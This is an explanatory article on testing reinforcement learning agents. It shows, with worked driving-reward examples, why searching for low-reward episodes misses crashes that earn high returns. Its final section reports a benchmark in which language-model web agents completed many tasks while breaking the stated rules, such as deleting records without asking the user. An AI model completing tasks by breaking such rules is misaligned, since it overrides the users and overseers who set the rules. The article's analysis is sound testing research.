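# Reward as a search objective in testing reinforcement learning agents, and the faults it misses

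## Testing a trained agent by searching for episodes that fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number called a reward for its actions, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Testers need to find out where the program fails before it is used, but there are too many possible situations to try them all, so they use a computer to search for failures. Many of these searches look for low reward, on the assumption that a program scoring badly is close to doing something wrong. This assumption is wrong when the behaviour that causes harm is itself rewarded. Low reward also can't guide the search when every safe run earns the same reward, because the reward then doesn't distinguish runs that nearly failed from runs that were never close to failing.

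### One drive and its return

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all the basic terms with a simple example of a driverless car cruising on a highway.

The agent is the program that drives the car. The state is a complete description of the road, the car and the traffic at a given time step. The agent usually receives only part of this information, called an observation, which here is the image from a camera at the front of the car. It then takes one of four actions: turn left, turn right, go straight or do nothing. Its policy is the rule that picks the action, in practice a trained neural network.

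Each step also brings a reward. In the highway example, the reward depends only on speed and is positive above 60 miles per hour and negative below. The drive ends after ten seconds or at the first collision. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching page, also gives a version that shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but the plain sum is enough for testing. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. The reward in this example has no term for collisions, so a crash affects the return only by removing the rewards the agent would have received in the remaining seconds.

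### What a test consists of

The tester leaves the trained agent unchanged and chooses the starting conditions for each episode, called the configuration. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source traffic simulator. Each configuration is a list of 66 numbers that specify the start and end of the route, the weather, the initial state of the car and the positions of the other vehicles. When the episode ends, a check called the oracle determines whether the agent passed. In these tests, the agent fails if the car collides or has not reached its destination within 200 steps.

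Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write this down compactly. A test case x is a pair: a starting state, and a key that fixes the simulator's random numbers so that the same test always unfolds in the same way. Running policy π on x produces a record of every state, action and reward, exec(x, π). The oracle applies a testing criterion TC to that record:

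O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), which is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

The record contains the rewards, but the criterion can ignore them. A collision check needs only the positions of the vehicles.

A failure counts against the agent only if another policy could have passed the same test. A car that starts one metre from a wall at full speed will crash under any policy, and Betten and colleagues note that such an unsolvable test is uninformative about the agent. They keep a test only when at least one of several policies passes it. Kang and colleagues likewise accept a crash as valid only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task.

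Testing by configuration differs from the better-known adversarial attack, which alters what the agent perceives while it is running, for example by adding small, calculated changes to the camera image until the agent picks a worse action. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such changes often lead to unrealistic states, and that testing with them measures how well the agent resists interference, not whether it meets its requirements. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, call their method adversarial, but their adversary only chooses starting conditions, and only from the range on which the agent trained. A crash from an ordinary starting position shows that the agent can fail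 even when nobody tampers with its camera.

### What random testing costs

The simplest way to pick configurations is at random, which *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes as the state of the practice. The number of tests needed to find a failure depends on the failure rate p, the share of configurations on which the agent fails. If every test is an independent draw, the probability that the first failure occurs on test k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average value of k is 1/p. Software testers call this average the F-measure (*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, 2019).

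For an agent that fails once in 1,000 configurations, finding the first failure takes 1,000 tests on average. But a tester who runs 1,000 tests has a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of seeing no failure and concluding that the agent is fine. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure, the tester needs about 3,000 tests.

Lin and colleagues took measurements that can be used to check the formula. They ran 100,000 random tests on each of four trained agents and counted the failures. They also measured, over twenty repetitions, how many random tests it took to reach the first failure.

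| Task | Failures in 100,000 tests | Expected tests to first failure (1/p) | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balance a pole on a cart) | 226 | 442 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft) | 164 | 610 | 533 |
| Mountain Car (rock a weak car up a hill) | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid (walk without falling) | 112 | 893 | 1,261 |

Averages over only twenty repetitions scatter by about a fifth in either direction, so the agreement is reasonable, with Humanoid the furthest off.

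Random testing is quick when an episode takes milliseconds, and it found its first Cart Pole failure in about 15 seconds. It takes longer when episodes are longer or the agent is better. Uesato and colleagues tested agents that drive a simulated racing car, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. For the median agent of five, random testing needed 1,000 episodes per failure, the same rate as in the calculation above, which took 2.7 hours. Their median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, or about 77 hours of simulation. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall would have required over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, so an evaluation of ordinary length would most likely have found none. On real roads, a manufacturer has to drive at least 100 million miles to show with reasonable confidence that a car crashes less than once in that distance.

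A clever search helps less with weaker agents, which fail often even in random tests. The CARLA agent that Kang and colleagues tested failed on 7.2 per cent of random configurations, or about one drive in 14. They also found that random testing beat many of the published methods, particularly on simple tasks, and complained that researchers often leave it out of their comparisons.

### The search loop

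A search tries to do better than chance by learning from the tests it has already run. The details differ from tool to tool, but most follow the pattern of a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding:

1. Draw a starting set of configurations, usually at random, and run the agent on each.
2. Score every finished episode with a fitness function, which turns the episode into a number.
3. Select the tests with the better scores. A common way is the tournament: pick a handful at random and favour the best of them.
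4. Vary the selected tests, either by changing one a little (mutation) or by joining parts of two (crossover).
5. Run the agent on the new tests and let the oracle record any failures.
6. Go back to the scoring, and continue until the testing budget, a fixed number of episodes or hours, runs out.

Some searches evolve whole episodes instead of configurations. Zolfagharian and colleagues cut two recorded episodes at a point where their states match and join the start of one to the end of the other. They must then check that the agent would take the actions in the joined episode.

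In this loop, the oracle determines which episodes count as failures, and the fitness function only guides which episodes the search tries next. A collision therefore counts as a failure even if its fitness score was poor. A bad fitness function wastes the search budget on episodes that are less likely to fail.

A useful fitness function must give different scores to tests that pass, with better scores for those closer to failure. Suppose two drives both end safely, but the car came within two metres of another vehicle in one and never within 40 metres in the other. If the fitness function is the smallest gap, and smaller is better, the search keeps the first drive and tries variations on it, such as slightly more speed or slightly less room. If the fitness function is the oracle's verdict, both drives score 0 and the search can't rank them. Until it happens to find a failure, it is effectively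 random testing. Uesato and colleagues had this problem with their humanoid, which fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a pass-or-fail signal gave an optimiser almost nothing to work with.

### Functional faults and reward faults

Return is an obvious candidate for that number, but a low return is not the same as a failure, and Zolfagharian and colleagues define the two separately. A faulty state is one that violates a stated requirement, such as the requirement that the car must not hit obstacles, regardless of how much reward the agent has collected by then. An episode that contains a faulty state has a functional fault. An episode e has a reward fault if r(e) ≤ τ, where r(e) is its return and τ is a threshold chosen by the tester. For example, an episode in which the car runs a stop sign has a functional fault, while one in which it arrives an hour late has a reward fault, even if it drove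 flawlessly.

One condition looks only at requirements and the other only at the return, so all four combinations can occur. In the highway example:

| | High return (above τ) | Low return (τ or below) |
|---|---|---|
| No functional fault | The car stays above 60 mph for the full ten seconds and touches nothing. | The car crawls along at 25 mph for the full ten seconds and touches nothing. |
| Functional fault | The car stays above 60 mph almost to the end, then hits another vehicle. | The car hits another vehicle in the first second, before it has earned much. |

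A tester who cares about safety wants to find episodes that end in a crash, whether their return is high or low. A search for low return favors episodes that earn little reward, whether or not they crash. It therefore favors early crashes but not fast drives that end in a collision, because those earn a high return. Zolfagharian and colleagues restrict their work to functional faults because they consider them more critical.

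Testing methods differ in how they separate reward faults from failures. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use separate procedures to test safety and performance. AgentFuzz, a tool that Kang and colleagues describe in their survey, labels an episode as failed when its total reward falls below a preset threshold. That is a reward fault, so a tester who reads the tool's output as a list of dangerous episodes will misread it. The CARLA oracle of Kang and colleagues mixes categories in another way, by labelling both collisions and late arrivals as "crash".

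On some popular benchmarks, failure and low return are the same thing. In Lin and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step and fails if it needs more than 200 steps, so an episode fails exactly when its return drops below −200. In their version of Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for each step it keeps the pole up and passes at 500, so any return under 500 is a failure. Good results on these two tasks are therefore no evidence that a testing tool works on agents whose faulty episodes earn high returns.

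### Why return came first

Return is an attractive search objective partly because testers can obtain it without extra work. The Farama Foundation's *Env* page documents Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. Gymnasium's step function carries out one action and returns a reward every time. It also returns a flag that shows whether the episode has ended, but according to the documentation, the ending can be good or bad, such as reaching the goal or walking into lava. Someone has to write the oracle for each new task, whereas the reward already exists because it was needed to train the agent.

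Return is also a number, so it can rank two passing episodes that the oracle both scores as 0. Lin and colleagues criticize reward guidance but grant that low rewards often accompany failures. One reason is that designers tend to subtract points for what they want to avoid. In the Lunar Lander task, for example, the agent loses 100 points for a crash.

A well-designed reward can even signal a failure before it happens. Zolfagharian and colleagues imagine a highway reward that subtracts points whenever the car gets close to the edge of its lane or to another vehicle. A search that lowers the return will then find drives with smaller and smaller margins, and small changes to those drives may well produce a collision. They say the reward must be designed properly for this to work, and that a reward covering every functional fault is hard to design for most real tasks. The reward for their own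 highway car does not meet this condition. It counts only speed, and every slow step lowers the return, so a search for the lowest return will mostly find cars driving safely at 25 miles per hour.

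## How an episode can earn a high reward and contain a collision

### Five drives on the highway

The highway reward of Zolfagharian and colleagues gives +1 for each time step above 60 miles per hour and −1 for each step below, so it can be calculated by hand. The paper doesn't specify how long a step lasts. The calculations below assume ten steps per second, or 100 steps in a full ten-second drive. The five drives are illustrations, not results from the paper.

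| Drive | What happens | Crash? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The car stays at 25 mph for all 100 steps. | No | −100 |
| B | The car stays just above 60 mph and keeps wide gaps. | No | +100 |
| C | The car goes far above 60 mph and crashes at step 95. | Yes | +95 |
| D | The car goes far above 60 mph and misses another vehicle by centimetres. | No | +100 |
| E | The car goes above 60 mph and crashes at step 20. | Yes | +20 |

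The tester is looking for C and E. D is also worth keeping, since moving one vehicle by a metre might turn it into a crash. A search for the lowest return ranks A first, then E, then C, with B and D tied for last. A genetic algorithm therefore favours A as a parent. If the car was slow in A because the traffic was heavy, the next generation will contain more heavy traffic, and the search will fill up with configurations in which the agent drives slowly and safely. No drive can score below −100 under this reward, so no other configuration can displace A by scoring lower.

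Return does carry some information about crashes. If each of the two crashes is paired with each of the three safe drives, the crash has the lower return in four of the six pairs. A tester who drew pairs at random would therefore find low return a fair sign of trouble. But a search looks for the lowest return available, which here belongs to A, the safe drive in the other two pairs.

### Adding a crash penalty

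The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty c when the car crashes. A fast drive that crashes at step k then returns k − c, so it ranks below drive A when k − c < −100, which means c > 100 + k. The penalty must exceed 120 for drive E and 195 for drive C, because the car in drive C collected rewards for longer before it crashed.

| Penalty c | Ranking, lowest return first |
|---|---|
| 0 | A (−100), E (+20), C (+95), B and D (+100) |
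| 100 | A (−100), E (−80), C (−5), B and D (+100) |
| 150 | E (−130), A (−100), C (−55), B and D (+100) |
| 250 | E (−230), C (−155), A (−100), B and D (+100) |

A penalty of 100 cancels everything a perfect fast drive earns, but it doesn't change the order. A penalty above 200 would rank every possible crash below A, even one on the last step.

The car in D touches nothing, so c doesn't affect D's return, which stays at +100, the same as B's. A penalty for closeness would separate the two. If the car lost one point for each of five steps spent too near another vehicle, D would fall to +95. A would still rank last, and D would rank below it only if the penalty for the near miss totaled more than 200 points.

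The highway reward therefore has more than one defect, and each of them also turns up separately in other tasks.

### Requirements that the reward leaves out

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list checks for reward functions, one of which is for missing attributes. If a designer leaves an outcome out of the reward, good and bad versions of that outcome earn the same reward. Their example is a reward that counts progress towards the destination but includes nothing about the passengers. The trained car may then accelerate and brake harshly, because rough driving doesn't lower its reward.

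An agent can also earn a higher reward by breaking a requirement that the reward function omits. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a car whose reward depends on its arrival time. The car arrives sooner if it drives through a stop sign, so that episode has a higher return than the same trip driven lawfully. Training will tend to produce this behaviour, and a search for low-return episodes will tend to miss it.

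In the Cart Pole experiment by Zolfagharian and colleagues, an episode can earn a high reward and still contain a fault. The agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole upright, up to 200, and the episode also ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. The researchers count leaving the track as a functional fault because it could damage the equipment, but they treat a falling pole as normal behaviour. The reward includes no separate penalty for leaving the track. Their trained agent averaged 124 points, so an episode in which the cart leaves the track at step 180 would score far above average despite the fault. If the pole instead fell at step 60, the episode would score far below average but contain no fault.

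In the version of Cart Pole that Lin and colleagues tested, any episode that ended early was a failure, so a faulty episode always scored lower than a passing one. The reward still couldn't guide a search towards the failures, because every passing test earned the same score. Both versions give one point per step, so whether a faulty episode can earn a high return depends on the requirement as well as the reward. A tester who adds a new requirement to an old task can't assume that the reward reflects it.

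### Penalties that are too small

A reward can include the right requirement but give it too little weight. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a four-state task. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe end state, and the other leads to the goal through an intermediate state. Each step subtracts one point, so the safe route loses two. If the penalty for the unsafe exit is also one point, the best policy is to take that exit every time. The safe route is better only when the penalty is greater than two.

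Driving rewards can have the same problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car +1.0 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the car continue after contact. A car that hits another vehicle once and then reaches its goal therefore scores +0.25, more than the 0 for a car that drives safely but doesn't arrive. The first car would score lower only if it collided a second time. Most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could score also ranked a drive that crashes halfway above a car that stays parked.

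The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page describes a simulator for a task much like the one above. By default, the agent makes one decision per second for 40 seconds, and a crash ends the episode. In the foundation's source code, a collision adds −1 to the step's reward, speed adds up to 0.4, and driving in the rightmost lane adds up to 0.1. The program then rescales the total so that the reward for each step is between 0 and 1.

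These defaults are enough to compare two cars in the leftmost lane, a comparison that the documentation doesn't make:

- The slow car never exceeds 20 metres per second and has no collision. It earns 0.667 per step, or 26.7 over the full 40 steps.
- The fast car drives at 30 metres per second and earns 0.933 per step. If it crashes at step 30, it has already collected 27.1 from the 29 steps before, even if the crash step itself pays nothing.

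A fast drive that crashes at step 30 or later outscores a slow drive that ends safely. If the fast car crashes on the last step, it loses less than one point out of 37.

### Penalties that apply only on contact

Many driving rewards penalize collisions directly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes versions in which the penalty grows with the damage or the speed at impact. Scaling by speed helps compare crashes, since a violent collision gets a lower reward than a light bump. But it doesn't change the reward for drive D, and according to the review, such rewards assess near-collisions and safer driving identically. The review also covers a penalty based on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed its motion. Because that time changes while the vehicles are still apart, the penalty can distinguish a near-collision from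 safer driving.

MetaDrive, another driving simulator, has a similar gap. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the agent receives a speed reward at every step, equal to its speed divided by 80 kilometres per hour. Penalties for hitting vehicles or objects come only at the end of the episode, when a single reward for the outcome replaces the others. Until then, a faster car earns a larger speed reward, however close it comes to other traffic.

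A reward function may omit safe distance deliberately. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page explains that its highway reward leaves out the gap to the vehicle ahead because a simple reward should let good driving emerge from training. The vehicle ahead might brake at any moment, so keeping a distance helps the agent avoid crashes even without a separate reward for distance.

This reasoning holds for training but not for testing. Suppose an agent follows the car ahead too closely in 1,000 training episodes and crashes in 20 of them. Those 20 crashes lower the average return for following too closely, and training relies on that average. A tester who scores one episode at a time doesn't see it. The other 980 episodes contain the same dangerous driving, but their returns look as good as a careful driver's, or better if the agent was also faster.

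A crash can also become unavoidable before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if nothing unsafe has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. Their example is a car that hasn't reached a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. Under the highway reward, a car in this position still earns +1 per step. If the crash in drive C became unavoidable at step 90, the agent earned the last five of its 95 points after it had failed.

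### How ending the episode changes the return

A crash usually ends the episode, which changes the return even when the reward has no collision term. Ending early raises the return if the remaining rewards would have been negative and lowers it if they would have been positive.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, shows the effect in an environment with only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. In one version every step gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to keep going. In the other every step gives −1, so the best policy is to end the episode immediately.

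When later rewards are positive, losing them can be a severe penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a direct test of this, in which an expert could halt the agent with an emergency stop. When each stop ended the episode, the agent learned to avoid stops even though the reward added for this stage of training was always zero. It avoided them so thoroughly that its success rate at the actual task collapsed.

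When rewards are negative, ending an episode early can raise its total reward. On the highway, a car that drives below 60 mph and crashes at step 50 scores −50, which is higher than drive A's −100. The version of Mountain Car that Zolfagharian and colleagues use subtracts one point per step. Reaching the top of the right-hand hill is a success, and crossing the left border is a functional fault. Their agent's episodes lasted 112 steps on average. If the step penalty were the whole reward, a car that crossed the left border at step 50 would score −50, and a car that reached the goal at step 112 would score −112. A search for low return would therefore choose the successful drive over the faulty one.

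Zolfagharian and colleagues prevent this by giving the unsafe exit the lowest reward. That probably explains why their agent's average return was −125, when 112 steps at −1 each would total only −112. The low reward for unsafe exits also made low return a better guide to faults in this experiment than it would have been with the −1 per step alone.

Agents learn to exploit early endings. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) simulated a pendulum that the agent had to balance upright, and ended the episode if the pendulum leaned too far. The agent received a penalty at every step. Some poor controller settings became attractive because they tipped the pendulum over quickly and ended the penalties. *Reward Redesign*, a weaker source because it is a developer's project notes, describes the same problem with a simulated car. The reward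 was about −0.5 per step for up to 5,000 steps, while a collision subtracted one point. Crashing at step 100 avoided roughly 2,400 points of further losses, so the agent learned to collide early.

Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest either a penalty for ending the episode or an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step the agent keeps going. The developer instead rescaled the reward to between 0 and 1, with 0 for a collision. This removes the incentive to crash early, but an episode with a late crash can still score well. A car that earns 0.8 per step and crashes at step 4,000 collects about 3,200 points, while one that earns 0.5 per step and drives safely for all 5,000 steps collects 2,500.

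The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in its highway simulator for the same reason. Its documentation also claims that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This isn't true in general when the agent's actions affect the length of the episode, and the simulator's weights show how much a constant can matter. Without the rescaling, the slow car in the leftmost lane would earn 0 over the whole drive and the fast car 0.4 per step. The fast car could crash on its fourth step and still earn more than the slow car, with three steps at 0.4 minus one point for the collision. With the rescaling, the slow car earns 0.667 per step for staying on the road without a collision, so the fast car has to avoid crashing until step 30 to earn more.

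Such a constant can determine whether a low return indicates a fault. The standard walking and hopping robots in reinforcement learning benchmarks receive an alive bonus, so one that falls early gets a low return. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their experiments because they didn't want the task reward to encode the safety objective implicitly. Without it, the return mostly measures how far the robot has moved forward, and a robot that runs fast and then falls may outscore one that walks slowly and stays upright.

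### How much a larger penalty would fix

If a penalty above 200 puts every crash at the bottom of the highway ranking, the designer could set it to 1,000 and consider the problem solved. Nangue Tasse and colleagues worked out how large a penalty needs to be in tasks where the agent must reach some end state. The reward for an unsafe end state has to be lower than

(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability,

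or lower than R_min if that is the smaller number. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter is the largest number of steps that an episode can be expected to last under any policy that eventually finishes. The controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a fully predictable task and approaches 0 as chance takes over. Below this threshold, the best policy is always one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible.

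For the highway, with rewards between −1 and +1, 100 steps and a controllability of 1, the formula gives −200, which matches the penalty needed for a crash on the last step. If chance reduced the controllability to 0.1, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

Many agents train with a discount factor, which makes a distant crash count for less than an immediate reward. Thomas and colleagues derive the penalty for this case. They treat an unsafe state as permanent and charge the agent a penalty p at every step from then on. Safe actions come out ahead if

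p > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where γ is the discount factor and H is the greatest number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. With rewards between −1 and +1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, p must be above 1.21. Paid all at once at the moment of the crash, that is about 121 points. If the car can be doomed for 50 steps before it hits anything, the figure rises to about 231. A designer therefore needs to know how early a crash becomes unavoidable, as well as how bad it is.

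Large penalties also make training harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid world and found that the agent took longer to learn when the penalty was large. Their algorithm estimates a suitable penalty from the agent's own predictions of future reward, so nobody has to guess it. Knox and colleagues discuss the risk that an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that any driving is too dangerous and get stuck standing still. They don't accept this as a reason for lenient rewards, since a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

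These problems affect whoever trains the agent. A tester can subtract a penalty of any size when scoring finished episodes, without changing the agent. The formulas also describe the best possible policy, but the trained agent only approximates it and may still crash. A collision penalty, however large, applies only to collisions, so the car that drives through a stop sign would keep its high return.

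Even for collisions, the penalty helps only once the search has found one, because it is the oracle's verdict multiplied by a large number. If the first set of tests contains no crash, the penalty applies to none of them, and the ranking is still A first, with B and D tied behind it. With c set to a million, the search would still begin by producing more slow drives. After the first crash, the search can vary the test that crashed and may find others nearby. But when an agent fails once in 1,000 configurations, finding that first crash is most of the difficulty. To get from drive B through drive D to a crash, the search needs a score that changes before contact, such as the smallest gap between the vehicles or a predicted probability of a fault.

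## How often good scores and violations occur together

### Nineteen driving papers

Some published driving rewards rank episodes in the wrong order, as in the illustration with five highway drives. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They took every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They then chose ten for closer study, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so the auditors wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

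In one check, Knox and colleagues compared two imagined drives. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the second, so it should have the higher return. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, and in seven of those nine, the drive that crashed had the higher return. They didn't calculate returns for the other nine papers, but from reading those rewards they expected a similar proportion.

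The check needs only the reward function and was done without running the agents, so it doesn't show that a search for low return would have failed on seven of the nine. An agent that always sets off never produces the parked episode. The search goes wrong only if such an agent has other safe episodes that score below its crashes, for example when it gets stuck behind a slow lorry.

A bad ranking also doesn't prove that the trained agents drove recklessly. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic tricks in the papers, and they suspect trial and error is the reason. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with the agent's driving. This trial and error removes rewards that produce obviously bad driving, but it doesn't check how the reward ranks a rare crash against a dull, safe trip.

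### When driving scores better than parking

The two rewards that passed this check failed a stricter one. Suppose a car can either stay parked (B) or set out on a trip. The trip ends in arrival (C) with probability p and otherwise in a crash halfway (A). The two choices have the same expected return when

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A),

where G is the return of an episode. Knox and colleagues call this value of p the indifference point. If the car arrives more often than that, driving has the better expected return, so p shows how many crashes are compatible with a good score.

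The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* is +1 for arriving and −0.75 for a collision. The simulator doesn't require a crash to end the trip, but if every crash did, a car that arrived on a fraction p of its trips and crashed on the rest would average p − 0.75 × (1 − p). This equals 0, the score of a parked car, when p is about 0.43. A car that crashed on about 57 per cent of its trips would therefore score as well on average as one that stayed parked.

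Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

The first term is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. In the example, the sum is 1.25 route lengths, or one crash every 12.5 kilometres on a 10-kilometre route.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often per kilometre as their estimate for the drunk teenager could still score better than a parked one. That estimate multiplies teenagers' ordinary crash risk by 37, so the strictest reward was compatible with roughly 74,000 times the ordinary teenage rate. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only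 collisions reported to the police, while a simulator can register every contact. One of the nine agents drove in a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards.

The equation also gives the penalty that a realistic standard would require. If a parked car earns 0, p / (1 − p) equals the crash penalty divided by the reward for arriving. If a car crashes once per 100,000 kilometres and each trip is 10 kilometres, the crash penalty must be about 10,000 times the reward for arriving for driving to break even.

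Testing requires much less of a reward than this, because a search compares single episodes, while the indifference point concerns an average over many trips. The search will rank a crash below a parked car as long as the crash has the lower return, which it does under the two rewards that passed the first check. Those rewards describe acceptable risk poorly, but a search for low return could still use them to tell the two episodes apart.

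### Points for good habits

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, and another two arguably did. Reward shaping adds points for behaviour that usually helps, instead of measuring only the outcome. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. None of the eight shaped rewards in the closer study came with a description that separated the shaping from the true objective.

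Shaping can misdirect a search for reasons unrelated to crash penalties. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a test, that move would lower the return, and a search for low return would keep the test because the agent avoided an accident.

Other shaping terms, such as a reward for distance from other vehicles, help the search by lowering the return of episodes with near misses. The tester therefore has to look at each term individually.

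### Reward designs since the audit

The audited papers are now at least six years old, but reward shaping remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists 13 works with a speed penalty intended for safety. It also describes penalties for jerky driving and for a short time to collision, and a small bonus for every step without a collision.

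Some recent reward functions still penalize a crash less than they reward an arrival. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car earns 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. If these were the only rewards, every trip ended in arrival or a collision, and a parked car scored 0, driving would break even with staying parked when the car arrived on 29 per cent of trips in the first design (38 per cent if the collisions were with pedestrians or cyclists) and 33 per cent in the second. Both designs also give rewards at every step, so the actual break-even rates will differ.

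In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), a car receives 0.25 points for each waypoint it passes. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. When C is 1, the penalty for a crash at 20 metres per second is 3 points, the value of 12 waypoints. A car that passes 13 waypoints and then crashes has a higher return from these two terms than a car that never moves. When C is 0.1, two waypoints are enough to outweigh a crash at the same speed. The weights are random to produce a varied population of drivers, but a tester can't compare returns between these agents without knowing their weights. The reward also has no penalty for running over a stop line.

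*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) presents a design that corrects much of the problem. It scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides, or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the return for that chunk becomes −5, regardless of any progress made in it. The reward also falls as the time to collision gets shorter. But the −5 replaces the return for only one chunk. If a tester added up the chunks of a long drive, the progress from earlier chunks would still count, and a drive with a late crash could again outscore a slow, safe one.

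*DriveMind* (2025) reports that baseline agents whose only reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise tend to stand still, which gives designers a reason not to rely on collision penalties alone. A tester can use this reward to rank every collision below every safe episode but, as with the oracle's verdict, can't use it to rank the safe episodes against each other.

### The default reward in HighwayEnv

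HighwayEnv, the Farama Foundation's highway simulator, makes it possible to calculate exactly when a drive that crashes scores higher than one that doesn't. A slow drive in the leftmost lane can score below a fast drive that ends in a late crash, as calculated in the previous section. A slow drive in the right lane is a fairer comparison, because the default reward favours that lane.

The speed part of the reward rises linearly from zero at 20 metres per second to its full value at 30. A car driving at 30 metres per second in the right lane earns the maximum 1 point per step. If it crashes, its return is the number of steps before the crash, plus at most a third of a point for the crash step. The table compares this car with safe drivers who stay in the right lane for all 40 steps, assuming constant speeds.

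| Speed of the safe car | Its return | The fast car scores higher if it crashes at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s or less | 29.3 | step 31 or later |
| 25 m/s | 34.7 | step 36 or later |
| 28 m/s | 37.9 | step 39 or later |

A fast drive that ends in a crash can thus outscore a slow safe one, but only if the crash comes in the last quarter of the episode. Reward-guided search does better with early crashes. The lowest possible return for a safe drive that stays on the road is 26.7, from a slow car in the leftmost lane. Any crash in the first 27 steps scores less than that, whatever the car's speed or lane, so among drives that stay on the road, a search for low return would rank all these crashes below every safe episode. Cars that leave the road complicate this, because they earn nothing while off it and the episode continues by default.

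Without the rescaling, the fast car would outscore the slowest safe car in the table if it crashed at step 11 or later, rather than at step 31 or later.

The calculation gives the reward these drives would receive if they occurred. It can't show how often a trained agent crashes late, or drives so slowly that it scores lower than it does in episodes where it crashes. Measuring how often these happen requires returns and collision records from real episodes.

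### Agents that finish the task and break a rule

Researchers have recorded success and violations separately for language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out office or computer tasks. The score is usually whether the agent completed the task, which may not be the reward used to train the model. But completing the task corresponds to a high return here, and breaking a rule corresponds to a functional fault. Driving simulators can similarly record a safety cost alongside the reward.

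*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web-browsing agents on 375 tasks in business software. At every step, the agents received the task's rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record. On average, they completed 24.3 per cent of the tasks, but only 15.0 per cent without breaking any rule (the paper's "completion under policy" rate). About 38 per cent of the completed tasks therefore included a violation.

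One agent, WebVoyager, had a much smaller gap, with 12.8 per cent completion and 10.3 per cent completion under policy. Levy and colleagues attribute this to weakness rather than safer behaviour, because WebVoyager seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply. Completion under policy was also lower on tasks with more rules, at 18.2 per cent with one rule and 7.1 per cent with five or more, while ordinary completion barely changed. All three agents used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

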